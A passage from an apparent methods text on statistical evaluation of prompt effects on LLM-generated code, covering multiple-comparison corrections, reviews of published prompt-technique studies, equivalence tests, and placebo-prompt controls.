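Some researchers reject corrections altogether. In *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990), Kenneth Rothman argues that corrections reduce false positives only by making researchers miss more real effects. He also says they rest on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, whereas science assumes that nature follows regular laws. He would rather follow some leads that turn out to be wrong than miss important findings.

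*What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests accompany it. In the example, a p-value of 0.011 is significant if the researcher measures one metric but not significant under Bonferroni if she measures 12, although the programs are the same. The article recommends describing which tests were run and why. In *Describing Data Requires No Adjustment for Multiple Comparisons*, Savitz and Olshan (1998) go further and say that researchers should seldom use hypothesis tests.

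Frane answers that the critics misdescribe the method. Bonferroni protects the conclusion about each individual hypothesis, even when some of the others are false, so it does not depend on the universal null hypothesis. The objection about accompanying tests is also much weaker when the researcher selects which result to report. If she chose her metric in advance and it was unaffected, she had a 1.1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.011 or less. If she measured 12 unaffected, independent metrics and presents the one with the smallest p-value, that chance is 12%, even though the programs are the same.

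Rothman's argument is strongest for exploratory work, where the purpose is to decide what to study next. A follow-up on one metric takes little effort when programs are easy to generate, so missing a real effect may be worse than chasing a false one. The researcher can then report all 12 estimates with unadjusted confidence intervals and call them leads. Benjamini and Hochberg consider their method useful even here, because too many false leads waste the next round of experiments. An uncorrected analysis is misleading when the paper shows only the significant metrics or presents a lead as an established effect.

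Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, also dislike corrections, but for a different reason. They doubt that any effect in social science is exactly zero, so they worry less about false positives than about estimates with the wrong sign or an exaggerated size. Their solution is a hierarchical Bayesian model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates that distribution from the data. It then pulls each estimate towards the overall average:

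**shrunken estimate = (μ/τ² + y/s²) / (1/τ² + 1/s²)**

Here y is the estimate for one metric, s is its standard error, μ is the average true effect across metrics, and τ is the spread of the true effects. Suppose the average effect is zero and one metric's estimate is three standard errors from zero. If the true effects have a spread of one standard error, the estimate shrinks to 1.5 standard errors, with an uncertainty of 0.71, and remains fairly convincing. If the spread is only half a standard error, the estimate shrinks to 0.6, with an uncertainty of 0.45, and could easily be noise. The results for the other metrics therefore help determine how seriously to take this one.

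Gelman and colleagues simulated eight schools with small differences in the effect of a coaching programme. Ordinary tests of the 28 pairs of schools found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. With a hierarchical model, the figures were 5% and 89%. Unlike the Bonferroni correction, the model also improves the estimates.

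Twelve code metrics are harder to treat as one group than eight schools that run the same programme. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that different outcomes need more elaborate models, for instance with separate averages for different kinds of test. The researcher would have to put her metrics on one scale, score them all in the same direction, and decide whether running time is informative about missing comments. She would also have to model the correlated noise. If the throwaway programs are a little longer by chance, many metrics shift together, and a model that treats their errors as independent will wrongly attribute that shift to a shared effect.

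Gelman and colleagues accept classical corrections where true effects are close to zero. One study reported that very attractive parents have more daughters, with a p-value of 0.015. They counted 20 comparisons that the study could have made, which lowers Bonferroni's threshold to 0.0025, and the result fails it. Whether the effects of prompts resemble that case or the schools is an empirical question, and the answer may differ between metrics. Telling a model that a script is throwaway could plausibly change how much error handling it writes, but may change the length of its variable names too little to matter.

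## What do published prompt comparisons show once chance is counted?

Kadam reviewed 628 studies, up to October 2026, of how different techniques affect code quality. These techniques include anything that changes the code a model produces, from an extra sentence in the prompt to retraining the model, and 113 of the studies are about prompting. Kadam then re-ran many of the techniques under the same conditions.

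### What the 628 studies measured

Of the studies' 737 evaluations of a technique, 561 (76%) reported an improvement in the quality they targeted. This count gives a study of ten tasks the same weight as a study of a thousand, and researchers rarely publish negative results. The count also relies on a language model's readings of the papers, which Kadam reviewed. A second reader disagreed with about one in five of the recorded directions of effect, so the true share could be anywhere from 55% to 82%.

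Only 70 studies (11%) measured a quality other than the one they targeted. A technique that makes code more secure could therefore make it slower or harder to read without anyone noticing. Most studies (84%) did measure correctness, but 161 of the 561 reported improvements had no correctness result.

Kadam found that 59% of the studies reported computing effort or cost. Few gave the competing techniques the same budget, and only a minority reported how much results varied between generations.

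A technique that uses more model calls than its baseline can score better just because of random variation between generations. Suppose the researcher in the example experiment asks for four programs per task and keeps the one with the fewest warnings. The lowest of four draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.03 standard deviations below the mean, so her average falls from 5.00 to 3.97 warnings per 100 lines with no change to the prompt. That drop is about five times the 0.2 she hoped to detect. A technique that uses four model calls per task should therefore have to beat 3.97 rather than 5.00.

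### A comparison with equal budgets

Kadam applied this stricter standard to ten techniques, including an instruction to write good code, a request to plan first, self-criticism, a second model call to review the code, and a loop that feeds analyser warnings back to the model. The baseline was best-of-n sampling, which generates n programs, drops those that fail the examples in the prompt, and keeps the one with the lowest weighted count of analyser findings.

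The main comparison covered Claude Opus 5.5, gpt-oss-120b and two versions of Gemma 4, with budgets of 1, 4, 8 and 16 calls per task. Separate benchmarks of roughly 100 to 700 tasks each measured correctness, maintainability, efficiency and security.

Kadam calculated the confidence intervals by taking paired differences between each technique and best-of-n and resampling them by task. The intervals therefore account for both the choice of tasks and generation noise. They have the same width for every technique on a given metric, model and budget, although some techniques probably vary more between tasks than others.

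Kadam ran each configuration three times and calls the variation between runs small, at about 0.39 of an interval's half-width. But a half-width is 1.96 standard errors, so if both techniques vary equally, this variation accounts for 2 × (0.39 × 1.96)² / 3, or about 39%, of the variance of the difference between them. Unlimited runs would narrow the intervals by about a fifth.

Of 1,272 comparisons with best-of-n, 536 showed significant differences, compared with about 64 expected by chance alone. After a Benjamini-Hochberg correction, 494 remained significant. Kadam also relies on patterns that repeat across models and benchmarks, not on single results.

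With four calls, every technique that leaves the model's weights unchanged produced fewer maintainability issues than a single call, but most did no better than best-of-n. Self-criticism, for example, removed 0.9 to 4.1 issues per 1,000 lines compared with a single call but left 4.2 to 5.4 more than best-of-n. The comparison slightly favours best-of-n, because the techniques that revise their code often stopped early and used only about 60% of their calls.

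Best-of-n selects programs by their analyser findings, which gives it an advantage on that metric, so Kadam also compared complexity, a judge's ratings and two security benchmarks. Across four models, this gives 16 results per technique. Best-of-n matched or beat the instruction in all 16, and it matched or beat planning, self-criticism, the reviewer and retrieved examples in 13 to 15 each. A "match" means only that the difference was within the interval. On CWEval, a set of 119 security tasks, the design had 80% power only for true differences of at least about 8 to 12 percentage points, depending on the model.

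The analyser loop produced code with 7.5 to 10.5 fewer analyser-reported maintainability issues per 1,000 lines than best-of-n, but the judge rated its code lower for all four models. A highly significant result on the metric a technique optimises is therefore weak evidence that the code is better in other ways.

### Asking for quality in a single call

With a budget of one call, neither side can select among programs, so the comparison tests only the prompt. Without the quality instruction, the models' code had 21 to 29 maintainability issues per 1,000 lines. Adding the instruction raised that number on all four models, by 4.0 to 7.1.

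Each increase is at least 3.5 standard errors from zero, enough to remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for 100 tests. These standard errors are approximate, because Kadam took them from the four-call comparisons. The programs were 9% to 14% longer with the instruction, but the number of issues rose by a larger percentage, so longer programs do not explain the result.

Complexity and judges' ratings hardly changed. The main judge's ratings rose by at most 0.14 points on a scale from 1 to 5, and a judge from another company did not confirm the increases. The intervals for these ratings are narrow enough to give 80% power to detect a true change of about 0.16 points on every model. The test was less sensitive for complexity, especially on the larger Gemma model.

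The finding is narrower than "asking for quality backfires", because the benchmark prompts already named a quality requirement, such as short functions or clear names, before the instruction was added. The four models also received the same tasks, so their agreement does not count as evidence from four independent samples of tasks.

### Sixty-six techniques against the same reference

Kadam then compared 66 published techniques on the larger Gemma model. Most were either among the most cited of their kind or recent techniques with the largest reported gains. Each had one primary metric: a Pylint score for maintainability, a score based on processor instructions for efficiency, or the share of programs that both worked and were secure.

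| Result against best-of-n | Techniques | Expected if no technique differed |
|---|---|---|
| Better, beyond the 95% interval | 1 | 1.65 |
| Within the interval | 43 | 62.7 |
| Worse, beyond the 95% interval | 22 | 1.65 |

The expected numbers come from the 2.5% chance of a false positive in each direction. If the comparisons were independent and no technique differed from best-of-n, the chance of at least one apparent win would still be 81%. CodeChain, the one winner, may be better than best-of-n, but this experiment does not establish that.

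Chance does not explain the 22 losses. All techniques with the same target are compared with one best-of-n score, so they would all look worse if that score were unusually good by chance. But even if half of the variance came from that score, it would have to be better than in 99 of 100 runs on all three metrics to push a third of the techniques below the interval.

Some of the losses may instead reflect unequal budgets. Best-of-n used 4.2 calls per task on average, while the typical prompting technique used 1.9 and the typical retrained model used one. Kadam therefore repeated the comparison with references closer to each family's budget. The number of techniques that improved on every metric for their target rose only from 16 to 19, without taking the intervals into account.

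Against a single call, 51 of the 66 techniques improved every target metric. If each had an even chance of improving a metric, about 33 would have done so, or fewer where a technique had to improve two metrics. So most of the techniques probably help, but this comparison doesn't show whether the benefit comes from their particular method or from the extra calls. That may not matter to a developer choosing between a technique and a single call, but a researcher who claims that the method itself improves code needs the comparison with best-of-n.

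Kadam could check 52 techniques against a published number, and 48 came within 5% of it in their original setting. This check was somewhat lenient, because Kadam could adjust an implementation up to twice and stopped once the number matched. Still, it suggests that the disappointing results are due more to weak baselines and favourable settings than to errors in the original measurements. Some decline was also likely because the selection favoured large reported gains, which tend to be overestimates.

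Some of the 43 techniques within the interval may still be better than best-of-n, since a real advantage of 5 points on CWEval had only about a 35% chance of reaching significance.

The choice of metric affected the results as much as the choice of baseline. Of the 29 security techniques, 23 produced code that triggered fewer warnings from a rule-based detector than best-of-n, but only 6 produced a larger share of programs that were both working and secure. All 22 efficiency techniques produced faster code than a single call did on one benchmark, but only 9 reduced the number of processor instructions, about as many as expected by chance.

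The choice of tasks could also reverse a conclusion. In the main comparison, seven techniques lowered the larger Gemma model's score on HumanEval+ by 7.7 to 11.1 points relative to a single call. On programming contests held after the model's training, their effects ranged from a 1.5-point loss to a 2.9-point gain. Each technique's interval on the contests excludes the loss it had on HumanEval+, so the two sets of tasks do seem to give different results. Kadam argues that losses as large as those on HumanEval+ would have been significant on the contests, but this is not certain, since the power to detect a 7.7-point loss was only about 68%. The results may differ because the model saw HumanEval+ during training, or because its starting score of 96% left little room to improve.

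### Two smaller studies

Kadam's re-evaluation made 13.69 million requests, and few studies have the budget for that many. *The Impact of Prompt Programming on Function-Level Code Generation* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2024) compared combinations of prompt techniques on a few hundred Python tasks. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* compared human programs with GPT-4o code produced in three ways: from a plain prompt (zero-shot), from a prompt with sample solutions (few-shot) and by a version of the model fine-tuned on such problems.

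| Study | Tasks | Generations per task and condition | Tests | Correction | How the tests treat tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadam, main comparison | About 100 to 700 per benchmark | 3 runs | 1,272 | Benjamini-Hochberg | Paired, with tasks resampled |
| Khojah and colleagues | 221 | 3 | 192 for complexity alone | None reported | Paired with human code for complexity; grouped by run for similarity |
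| *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* | From a collection of 10,000; 480 for the fine-tuned model | 1 | 45 | None reported | Unpaired |

### Thirty-two prompts for every task

Khojah and colleagues tested five additions to a prompt: input and output examples, a request to think step by step, the persona of a developer who writes clean code, the function's signature (its name and inputs), and a list of available packages. They used every combination, for 32 prompts per task and 7,072 in total. They ran each prompt three times on each of three models, producing 63,648 programs.

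This factorial design uses programs efficiently because each addition appears in 16 of the 32 prompts, so every program helps estimate the effects of all five additions. The design also shows whether an addition works only in certain combinations.

For GPT-4o, the share of correct programs ranged from 47.1% with the worst prompt to 57.5% with the best. Even if all 32 were equally good, chance would produce an expected gap of about 4.1 times the standard error of a single prompt's score:

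- For these 221 tasks, only generation noise matters. The number of correct programs varied by about 12 out of 7,072 between runs, which implies a standard error of about 0.55 points per prompt and a chance gap of about 2 points.
- For tasks of this kind in general, the prompts' effects also vary from task to task. If the variance of a paired difference were as large as in Wang's planning rule for two models, the chance gap could reach about 10 points.

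The observed gap is therefore real for these tasks, but it is weak evidence about other tasks. The regression gives better evidence because it pools all the prompts that contain an addition. Adding the signature improved correctness on all three models, and adding the examples improved it on two. A regression with every interaction has 31 effects per model, so about five of the 93 would be significant by chance. An isolated interaction on one model could therefore easily be chance.

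Khojah and colleagues compared the programs with human solutions using a mixed-effects model with random effects for the three runs. The runs hardly differed, and the model left out a major source of variation, the kind of task. Success rates ranged from around 90% on the easiest kind to between 31% and 41% on the hardest.

**Code smells.** The study measured quality only on programs that passed their tests, which can create false differences between prompts. Among GPT-4o's passing programs, 71% lacked a description of the function when the prompt included only examples, compared with 22% when it combined step-by-step thinking, the persona and the package list. Khojah and colleagues argue that such differences are too large for this selection to explain entirely, and a simple calculation supports them. Suppose the examples prompt had the highest pass rate in the study, the combined prompt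 had the lowest, and the examples prompt solved every task that the combined prompt solved. Even if all the extra programs that passed with the examples prompt lacked a description, at least 65% of its remaining passing programs would lack one too, still far above 22%.

Chance is not a plausible explanation for that difference either. It is about eight standard errors from zero even if each task counts only once, so it would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 4,960 possible pairs of prompts and smells. The study reports percentages without a significance test, so it doesn't establish whether the smaller differences between prompts are more than chance.

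**Complexity.** The study's conclusion that the persona, step-by-step thinking and package list reduce complexity has much weaker support. The tests compared each prompt's programs with human code, not with programs from the plain prompt. On GPT-4o, the plain prompt's code was significantly simpler than human code (p = 0.017) and the persona's was not (p = 0.052), but this does not show that the two prompts differ. By the study's effect size measure, the persona's code was no simpler than the plain prompt's on any of the three models.

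The tables list 44 significant differences from human code. Chance alone would produce about ten in 192 tests, so the models' passing programs were probably somewhat simpler. But only one of the listed differences remains significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 192 tests, while at least 14 remain significant after the less strict Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

Khojah and colleagues associated the clean-code persona with fewer code smells, while Kadam found more analyser issues when the prompt asked for quality. The studies used different models, tasks and wordings, and only Kadam included failing programs. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, so neither result supports a general rule about asking for quality.

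### When percentages hide the counts

The comparison of zero-shot, few-shot and fine-tuned code reports bugs found by the analyser SonarQube as percentages. In *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?*, these percentages add up to 100% across the four sets of programs, so each is a share of all the bugs found and not a rate per program. They are also multiples of 1/64, 1/362 and 1/73 for the three levels of difficulty, which makes it possible to recover the counts:

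| Questions | Human | Zero-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned | Total bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 57 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| Interview | 301 | 14 | 14 | 33 | 362 |
| Competition | 69 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 73 |

The study compared the conditions using odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and an odds ratio divides one group's odds by another's. For introductory questions, the reported odds ratio between few-shot and zero-shot code is 0.41, which equals (3/97) / (7/93). The calculation seems to have treated shares of about 3% and 7% as 3 and 7 programs out of 100. If so, the p-values would not depend on the total number of bugs the analyser found.

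This changes the conclusion about fine-tuning, which the study credits with "exceptional reliability". The fine-tuned model answered only 160 questions at each level, so it would have a small share of the bugs even if its programs were of ordinary quality. On interview questions, it still had 33 bugs compared with 14 for zero-shot code, a difference the study reports as not significant. If both models answered the same number of questions and the bugs were independent, the p-value would be about 0.01. If the zero-shot model answered more questions, the gap in bugs per program would be even larger.

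The study can also establish little about the two prompts. Zero-shot code had 20 bugs and few-shot code had 18, so the study could detect only a large difference. Few-shot programs were correct in 13 of 15 sampled cases and zero-shot programs in 8 of 15, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.11 for the difference. The few-shot prompts also included human solutions to the same question, so the model could have copied an answer.

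Human programs had 427 bugs, and the gap is too large to be due to chance. But the collection includes several human solutions per question, so part of the gap may exist because there were more human programs.

### Which human code serves as the baseline

Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, by contrast, found on average 63% more code smells in Java programs from four older models than in human-written reference solutions. The increase ranged from 42% for Falcon to 85% for Codex.

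The two studies compared generated code with very different human programs. Paul and colleagues took theirs from textbooks and highly rated Stack Overflow answers. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* took its programs mostly from contest and practice sites, and acknowledges that their writers may have given quality low priority. The studies also used different languages, models and analysers. A confidence interval around either result would describe chance variation in the comparison with that study's own human programs, and more tasks could make the two results highly significant in opposite directions.

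Paul and colleagues also divided their tasks by topic and complexity to find where generated code is weakest. The worst of many subgroups will usually look worse than it is. Their finding that the gap grows with task complexity is less prone to this problem than a ranking of topics, because it describes one trend across all the tasks.

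## How can a study show that a prompt makes no difference?

The claim that a model keeps its standards in every context is a claim that context makes no difference. A non-significant result does not support this claim, because a small experiment often misses a real effect. If the throwaway description adds 0.2 warnings per 100 lines, an experiment with 40 tasks and one generation per condition will miss the increase 86% of the time.

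An experiment can show that an effect is smaller than a stated limit, but not that it is exactly zero, because any finite amount of data is compatible with a very small effect. Researchers often overlook this. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, searched one psychology journal and found the words "no effect" in 108 articles, almost all of which relied on a non-significant result.

### Two one-sided tests

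An equivalence test reverses the usual null hypothesis. The researcher chooses a margin, the smallest difference that would matter, before she sees the data. Her null hypothesis is that the true difference is at least that large, and she can claim equivalence only by rejecting it. With a margin of 0.2 warnings per 100 lines, an observed average difference d̄ and a standard error SE, she needs both of these results:

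- (d̄ + 0.2) / SE is at least 1.645, which rejects a true difference of −0.2 or lower.
- (d̄ − 0.2) / SE is at most −1.645, which rejects a true difference of 0.2 or higher.

Each test has a 5% significance level. Both tests are significant exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2. The interval is 90% because it leaves 5% on each side. The researcher doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because both must be significant and the true difference can't be beyond both limits at once.

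She can also run the ordinary test against zero, which gives four possible outcomes:

| Tasks (10 generations per condition) | Observed difference | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.03 | −0.11 to 0.17 | −0.14 to 0.20 | Equivalent |
| 40 | 0.15 | 0.01 to 0.29 | −0.02 to 0.32 | Inconclusive |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.11 to 0.39 | 0.08 to 0.42 | Different from zero, perhaps by enough to matter |
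| 228 | 0.10 | 0.04 to 0.16 | 0.03 to 0.17 | Different from zero, but by less than the margin |

Her original result, a difference of 0.15, is inconclusive. It is compatible both with no effect and with one larger than the margin.

With 40 tasks, the observed difference must be within 0.06 of zero to pass, because 0.2 − 1.645 × 0.085 = 0.06. If the true effect is zero, this happens in only about 52% of experiments. In the notation of the earlier sample-size formula, the number of tasks needed is

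**n = (z(α) + z(β/2))² × (ω² + σ₁²/K₁ + σ₂²/K₂) / margin²**

For 80% power, z(α) is 1.645 and z(β/2) is 1.28. The error rate β is halved because chance can push the estimate too far in either direction. She would need 63 tasks, slightly more than the 57 needed to detect a difference of 0.2.

This formula assumes a true effect of exactly zero. A small real effect makes equivalence harder to show:

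| Margin | True difference | Tasks for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 81 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 249 |

With a margin of 0.1, 40 tasks would be too few, because the 90% interval would be 0.28 wide and could not fit between −0.1 and 0.1.

To show only that throwaway code is not worse, the researcher can drop the lower limit. This non-inferiority test needs 45 tasks instead of 63. Showing that no context makes a difference takes more tasks. If she compares five descriptions with the production one, all five tests must pass, so she doesn't have to correct for multiple tests. But if the results were independent and each test had 80% power, all five would pass only 33% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take 98 tasks.

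### How to justify a margin

The result of an equivalence test can depend on the margin, so the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* advises researchers to state the margin wherever they state the conclusion, including in the abstract. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of language models as mathematics tutors, compared all 15 pairs of its six conditions. Three pairs were equivalent with a margin of 5 percentage points, and all 15 were equivalent with a margin of 10.

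The best justification for a margin is a practical consequence, such as developer time. For the team in the earlier example, a difference of 0.2 means about eight hours of extra work a month, so a margin of 0.2 is reasonable only if the team would not change its prompts to save that time.

A margin can also be the smallest difference that people notice. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* describes a study of whether women's faces redden during the fertile phase of their cycle as a signal to men. The redness increased, but by less than the naked eye can detect, so the result counted against the theory. For code, a researcher could show developers pairs of programs and find the smallest difference in warnings at which they reliably prefer one.

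Other justifications are weaker. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used a margin of 5 points because the gap between the best models and the rest was 30 to 48 points. But a difference much smaller than that gap can still matter. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) chose 3 points on a 100-point scale, partly because human raters usually disagree by more than that. Disagreement about single translations is a poor guide to how large a difference in averages matters, since averaging removes much of it. The study also usefully reports results for margins of 5 and 7 points.

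The other reason for the 3-point margin was that it is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores. Campbell and Gustafson (2021), in *re:Linde et al. (2021)*, object to margins calculated from the observed standard deviation, because the hypothesis then depends on the data meant to test it. Noisier data would also give a wider margin. Fixing the margin in the metric's own units is safer.

If theory and practice give no basis for choosing a margin, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the available sample can reliably test. In the example, that margin is 0.25 with 40 tasks and 0.50 with 10. Readers can at least see from the wider margin how little a small experiment can rule out, but a difference of 0.50 could still be important.

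### Bayesian alternatives

Bayesian methods start from a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each effect size is before the experiment, and update it with the data. The researcher can then check whether the most credible values lie inside a region of practical equivalence, the same range used in an equivalence test. If she observes a difference of 0.03 with 40 tasks and uses a flat prior, which treats all effect sizes as equally plausible, there is a 97% probability that the true difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2.

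A Bayes factor instead compares how well two hypotheses predict the data. One is usually that the effect is exactly zero, and the other is a range of possible effects. The result depends heavily on the range chosen. If the alternative is that effects are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the observed difference of 0.03 favours zero by a factor of only 1.5. With a standard deviation of 0.2 the factor is 2.4, and with 1.0 it is 11. The factor grows because a wider alternative gives more probability to effects much larger than the one observed, so it predicts the data less well.

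*Making 'null effects' informative* (Harms and Lakens, 2018) applies these methods to one invented trial of meditation for back pain. Pain fell by 1.9 mm more with meditation than without, on a 100 mm scale where patients notice a change of about 9 mm. The equivalence test and the region of practical equivalence both clearly excluded an effect of 9 mm. The Bayes factor instead compared zero with an effect like that of similar therapies. It favoured zero by a factor of only 2.95, because some of those therapies had quite small effects.

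Power alone gives little reason to prefer one of these methods over another. An earlier simulation study recommended Bayes factors because equivalence tests rarely succeeded in small samples. Campbell and Gustafson repeated it with every method set to the same false-positive rate, and the differences almost disappeared. The usual equivalence test, a pair of one-sided tests, was still somewhat less powerful in the smallest samples. Keeping false claims of equivalence at 5% required a Bayes factor threshold between 4 and 196, depending on the design. For the example experiment, the equivalence test is the simplest choice, and a Bayesian analysis is worth the extra work if the researcher has good prior information.

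### Pass-or-fail results

When each program simply passes or fails, the evidence about a difference comes from the tasks on which the two conditions disagree. McNemar's test counts the tasks that only the first condition solved and those that only the second solved, then asks whether the split is more uneven than coin flips would produce. If the conditions disagree on a share p of tasks, an equivalence test with 80% power needs about

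**n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p / margin²**

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) applies this kind of test to compression, which makes a model smaller by storing its numbers less precisely. Developers often say that compression leaves quality unchanged. Singh checked 16 such claims, and none had a margin stated in advance. In 145 of 1,707 comparisons, the original and compressed models scored exactly the same, but in 128 of those they got different questions right.

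Singh also gives tables of sample sizes, but the samples are too small for the stated 80% power. Singh's formula uses 0.84 where Lakens uses 1.28, so it accounts for an unlucky estimate in only one direction, and the true power is about 60%. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, a margin of 2 points requires about 3,000 questions, not the 2,164 in the table. Singh's sample sizes do suit the one-sided claim that a compressed model is not worse.

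### Placebo prompts

A study can also find a real difference but attribute it to the wrong cause. Any added instruction makes a prompt longer and changes its form, and either change could affect the output. A placebo prompt adds text of similar length and form but leaves out the content that is supposed to matter. For a prompt that describes the code as throwaway, the placebo could be "This code is for the team on the third floor."

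*Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) tested whether a list of French–English word pairs helped a small French language model on English tests. The list raised scores by 2.33 points, but a list of unrelated statements raised them by 2.60. The study had first measured gains of 5 to 9 points, partly because the version with the list also used a different answer format.

*Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) compared data-science instructions with a placebo, guidance about office supplies matched to them in length. The model completed 67.5% of tasks with the real instructions, 66.9% with the placebo and 68.3% with neither. The 95% interval for the real instructions' advantage over the placebo runs from −2.2 to 3.4 points. A 90% interval would run from about −1.8 to 3.0, so the data exclude a 5-point benefit but not a 2-point one.

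The researcher must compare the real prompt directly with the placebo, instead of comparing each of them with no prompt.

### A prompt that borrows from Karl Popper

The philosopher Karl Popper held that science advances by trying to refute its own hypotheses. İşcan (2026), in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, studied a prompt that asks a model to do this with code, by treating each program as a conjecture and designing severe tests that could break it. The preregistered study compared four conditions:

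- **No added prompt.**
- **Labels only.** This version kept the Popperian section headings but removed the procedure under them.
- **A placebo.** This was general advice on good programming, of about the same length as the full prompt.
- **The full prompt.** It included the headings, the procedure and a formula for how severe a test is.

İşcan used HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with many more tests per problem. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote one program per problem. A very small model, Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, wrote eight per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed.

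| Condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6, one program (163 problems) | Qwen 0.5B, best of eight (164 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| No added prompt | 95.1% | 34.8% |
| Labels only | 95.7% | 56.7% |
| Placebo | 96.9% | 54.3% |
| Full prompt | 95.7% | 56.7% |

The full prompt helped the small model a great deal, but the labels alone helped just as much and the placebo nearly as much. The paired comparisons give the strength of the evidence:

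| Full prompt compared with | Difference (points) | Solved only with the full prompt / only with the other | McNemar p-value | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added prompt, Sonnet | +0.6 | 3 / 2 | 1.00 | −1.8 to 3.1 |
| Labels only, Sonnet | 0.0 | 2 / 2 | 1.00 | −2.5 to 2.5 |
| Placebo, Sonnet | −1.2 | 1 / 3 | 0.62 | −3.7 to 1.2 |
| No added prompt, Qwen | +22.0 | 43 / 7 | 0.0000002 | 14.0 to 29.9 |
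| Labels only, Qwen | 0.0 | 12 / 12 | 1.00 | −6.1 to 6.1 |
| Placebo, Qwen | +2.4 | 18 / 14 | 0.60 | −4.3 to 9.2 |

In the pilot, which had only seven problems, the full prompt appeared to raise Sonnet's score by 14 points. That was a single extra solution, and the gain disappeared with 163 problems. This is an extreme case of how small samples exaggerate effects.

**Sonnet had almost no room to improve.** İşcan had predicted a gain of at least 5 points. Without any added prompt, Sonnet already solved 155 of the 163 problems, so even a perfect score would have been a gain of only 4.9 points. All six comparisons between Sonnet's conditions met the 5-point equivalence margin, but because of this ceiling effect, they show equivalence only on problems that Sonnet nearly always solves. The full prompt might still help on harder ones. Researchers can use a pilot to check for a ceiling and choose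 harder tasks before the main experiment.

Near the ceiling, the intervals also depend on very few problems. The placebo solved two problems that the labels-only version failed, and the labels-only version solved none that the placebo failed. The interval for that comparison ends at zero because resampling the problems cannot produce a kind of result that isn't in the data.

**Some results for the small model are inconclusive.** The interval for the full prompt against the placebo extends to 9.2 points, so the Popperian content could still add 5 points or more. The comparison with the labels-only version is borderline. İşcan required the 95% interval to fit within the margin and did not claim equivalence. The usual 90% interval, from about −4.9 to 4.9, would just fit, but only because the scores were exactly tied. At this rate of disagreement, a study would need about 500 problems for 80%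 power.

**The source of the 22-point gain is uncertain.** The placebo contained real programming advice, so its success does not show that any text of that length would help. The gain could also come from formatting, because a program counted as a failure if the grader could not find the function in the model's answer. İşcan has not yet published a breakdown of the failures. With no added prompt, the small model's first program passed 5.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% with the full prompt. The study did not collect first-program results for the labels-only version or the placebo, so it can't show whether they close this gap too.

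**A model judge, by contrast, rated answers higher with the added prompt.** Sonnet rated answers to three hand-written cases on a scale from 0 to 20. The average rose from 4.6 with no added prompt to 9.1 with labels only and 14.4 with the full prompt. İşcan then gave the judge an answer that contained the labels but no code and no procedure. It received 10, while genuine answers under the matching condition averaged 14.0. The judge's ratings were very similar when repeated, so checking their consistency would not have revealed that it gave credit for labels without content.

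İşcan's follow-up, *Form, Not Content?* (2026), tested whether small models use information about their errors when they retry a failed program. Of 40 hard cases, the models solved 10 with real error information and 12 with a placebo of the same form. The study states that this result is not evidence of equivalence. The observed gap is 5 percentage points, so no equivalence test with a 5-point margin could have passed.

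### Averages that hide opposite effects

The full prompt and the labels-only version had equal scores on the small model, but their results differed on 24 problems. Each prompt may help with different problems, or the differences may be due to chance. If 48 of the problems had an even chance of being solved in eight attempts, and the outcomes of all the others were certain, two runs of the same prompt would also differ on about 24. A study would have to repeat the best-of-eight procedure under each prompt to tell the two explanations apart.

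*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) asked each of 198 difficult science questions 100 times per prompt. For GPT-4o, "Please answer the following question" and "I order you to answer the following question" gave no significant difference overall. But with the polite version, GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often on one question and 63 points less often on another. The report tabulates the ten largest differences in each direction without a correction, and 17 of those 20 would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 198 questions. The tests assume that the 100 runs are independent, which is doubtful at temperature 0, where server conditions can affect many runs alike. The differences also may not be due to politeness, since an equally polite rewording might have caused similar ones.

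In the example experiment, the effect of the description varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.3. Even if the average effect were zero, about half of the tasks would have a true difference of more than 0.2 in one direction or the other. An equivalence test on the average therefore can't support a claim about every task. To test for variation between tasks, the researcher can add up the squared deviations of her 40 task differences from their average and divide the sum by 0.2, the variance the differences would have from generation noise alone.

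If the effect is the same on every task, the result averages 39 and exceeds 54.6 in only 5% of experiments. If the description instead adds 0.5 warnings on half of the tasks and removes 0.5 on the other half, the result averages 89 and the test detects the variation more than 95% of the time. By contrast, an equivalence test on the average of 100 such tasks would pass in about 82% of experiments, even though the number of warnings on every task changes by more than twice the margin.

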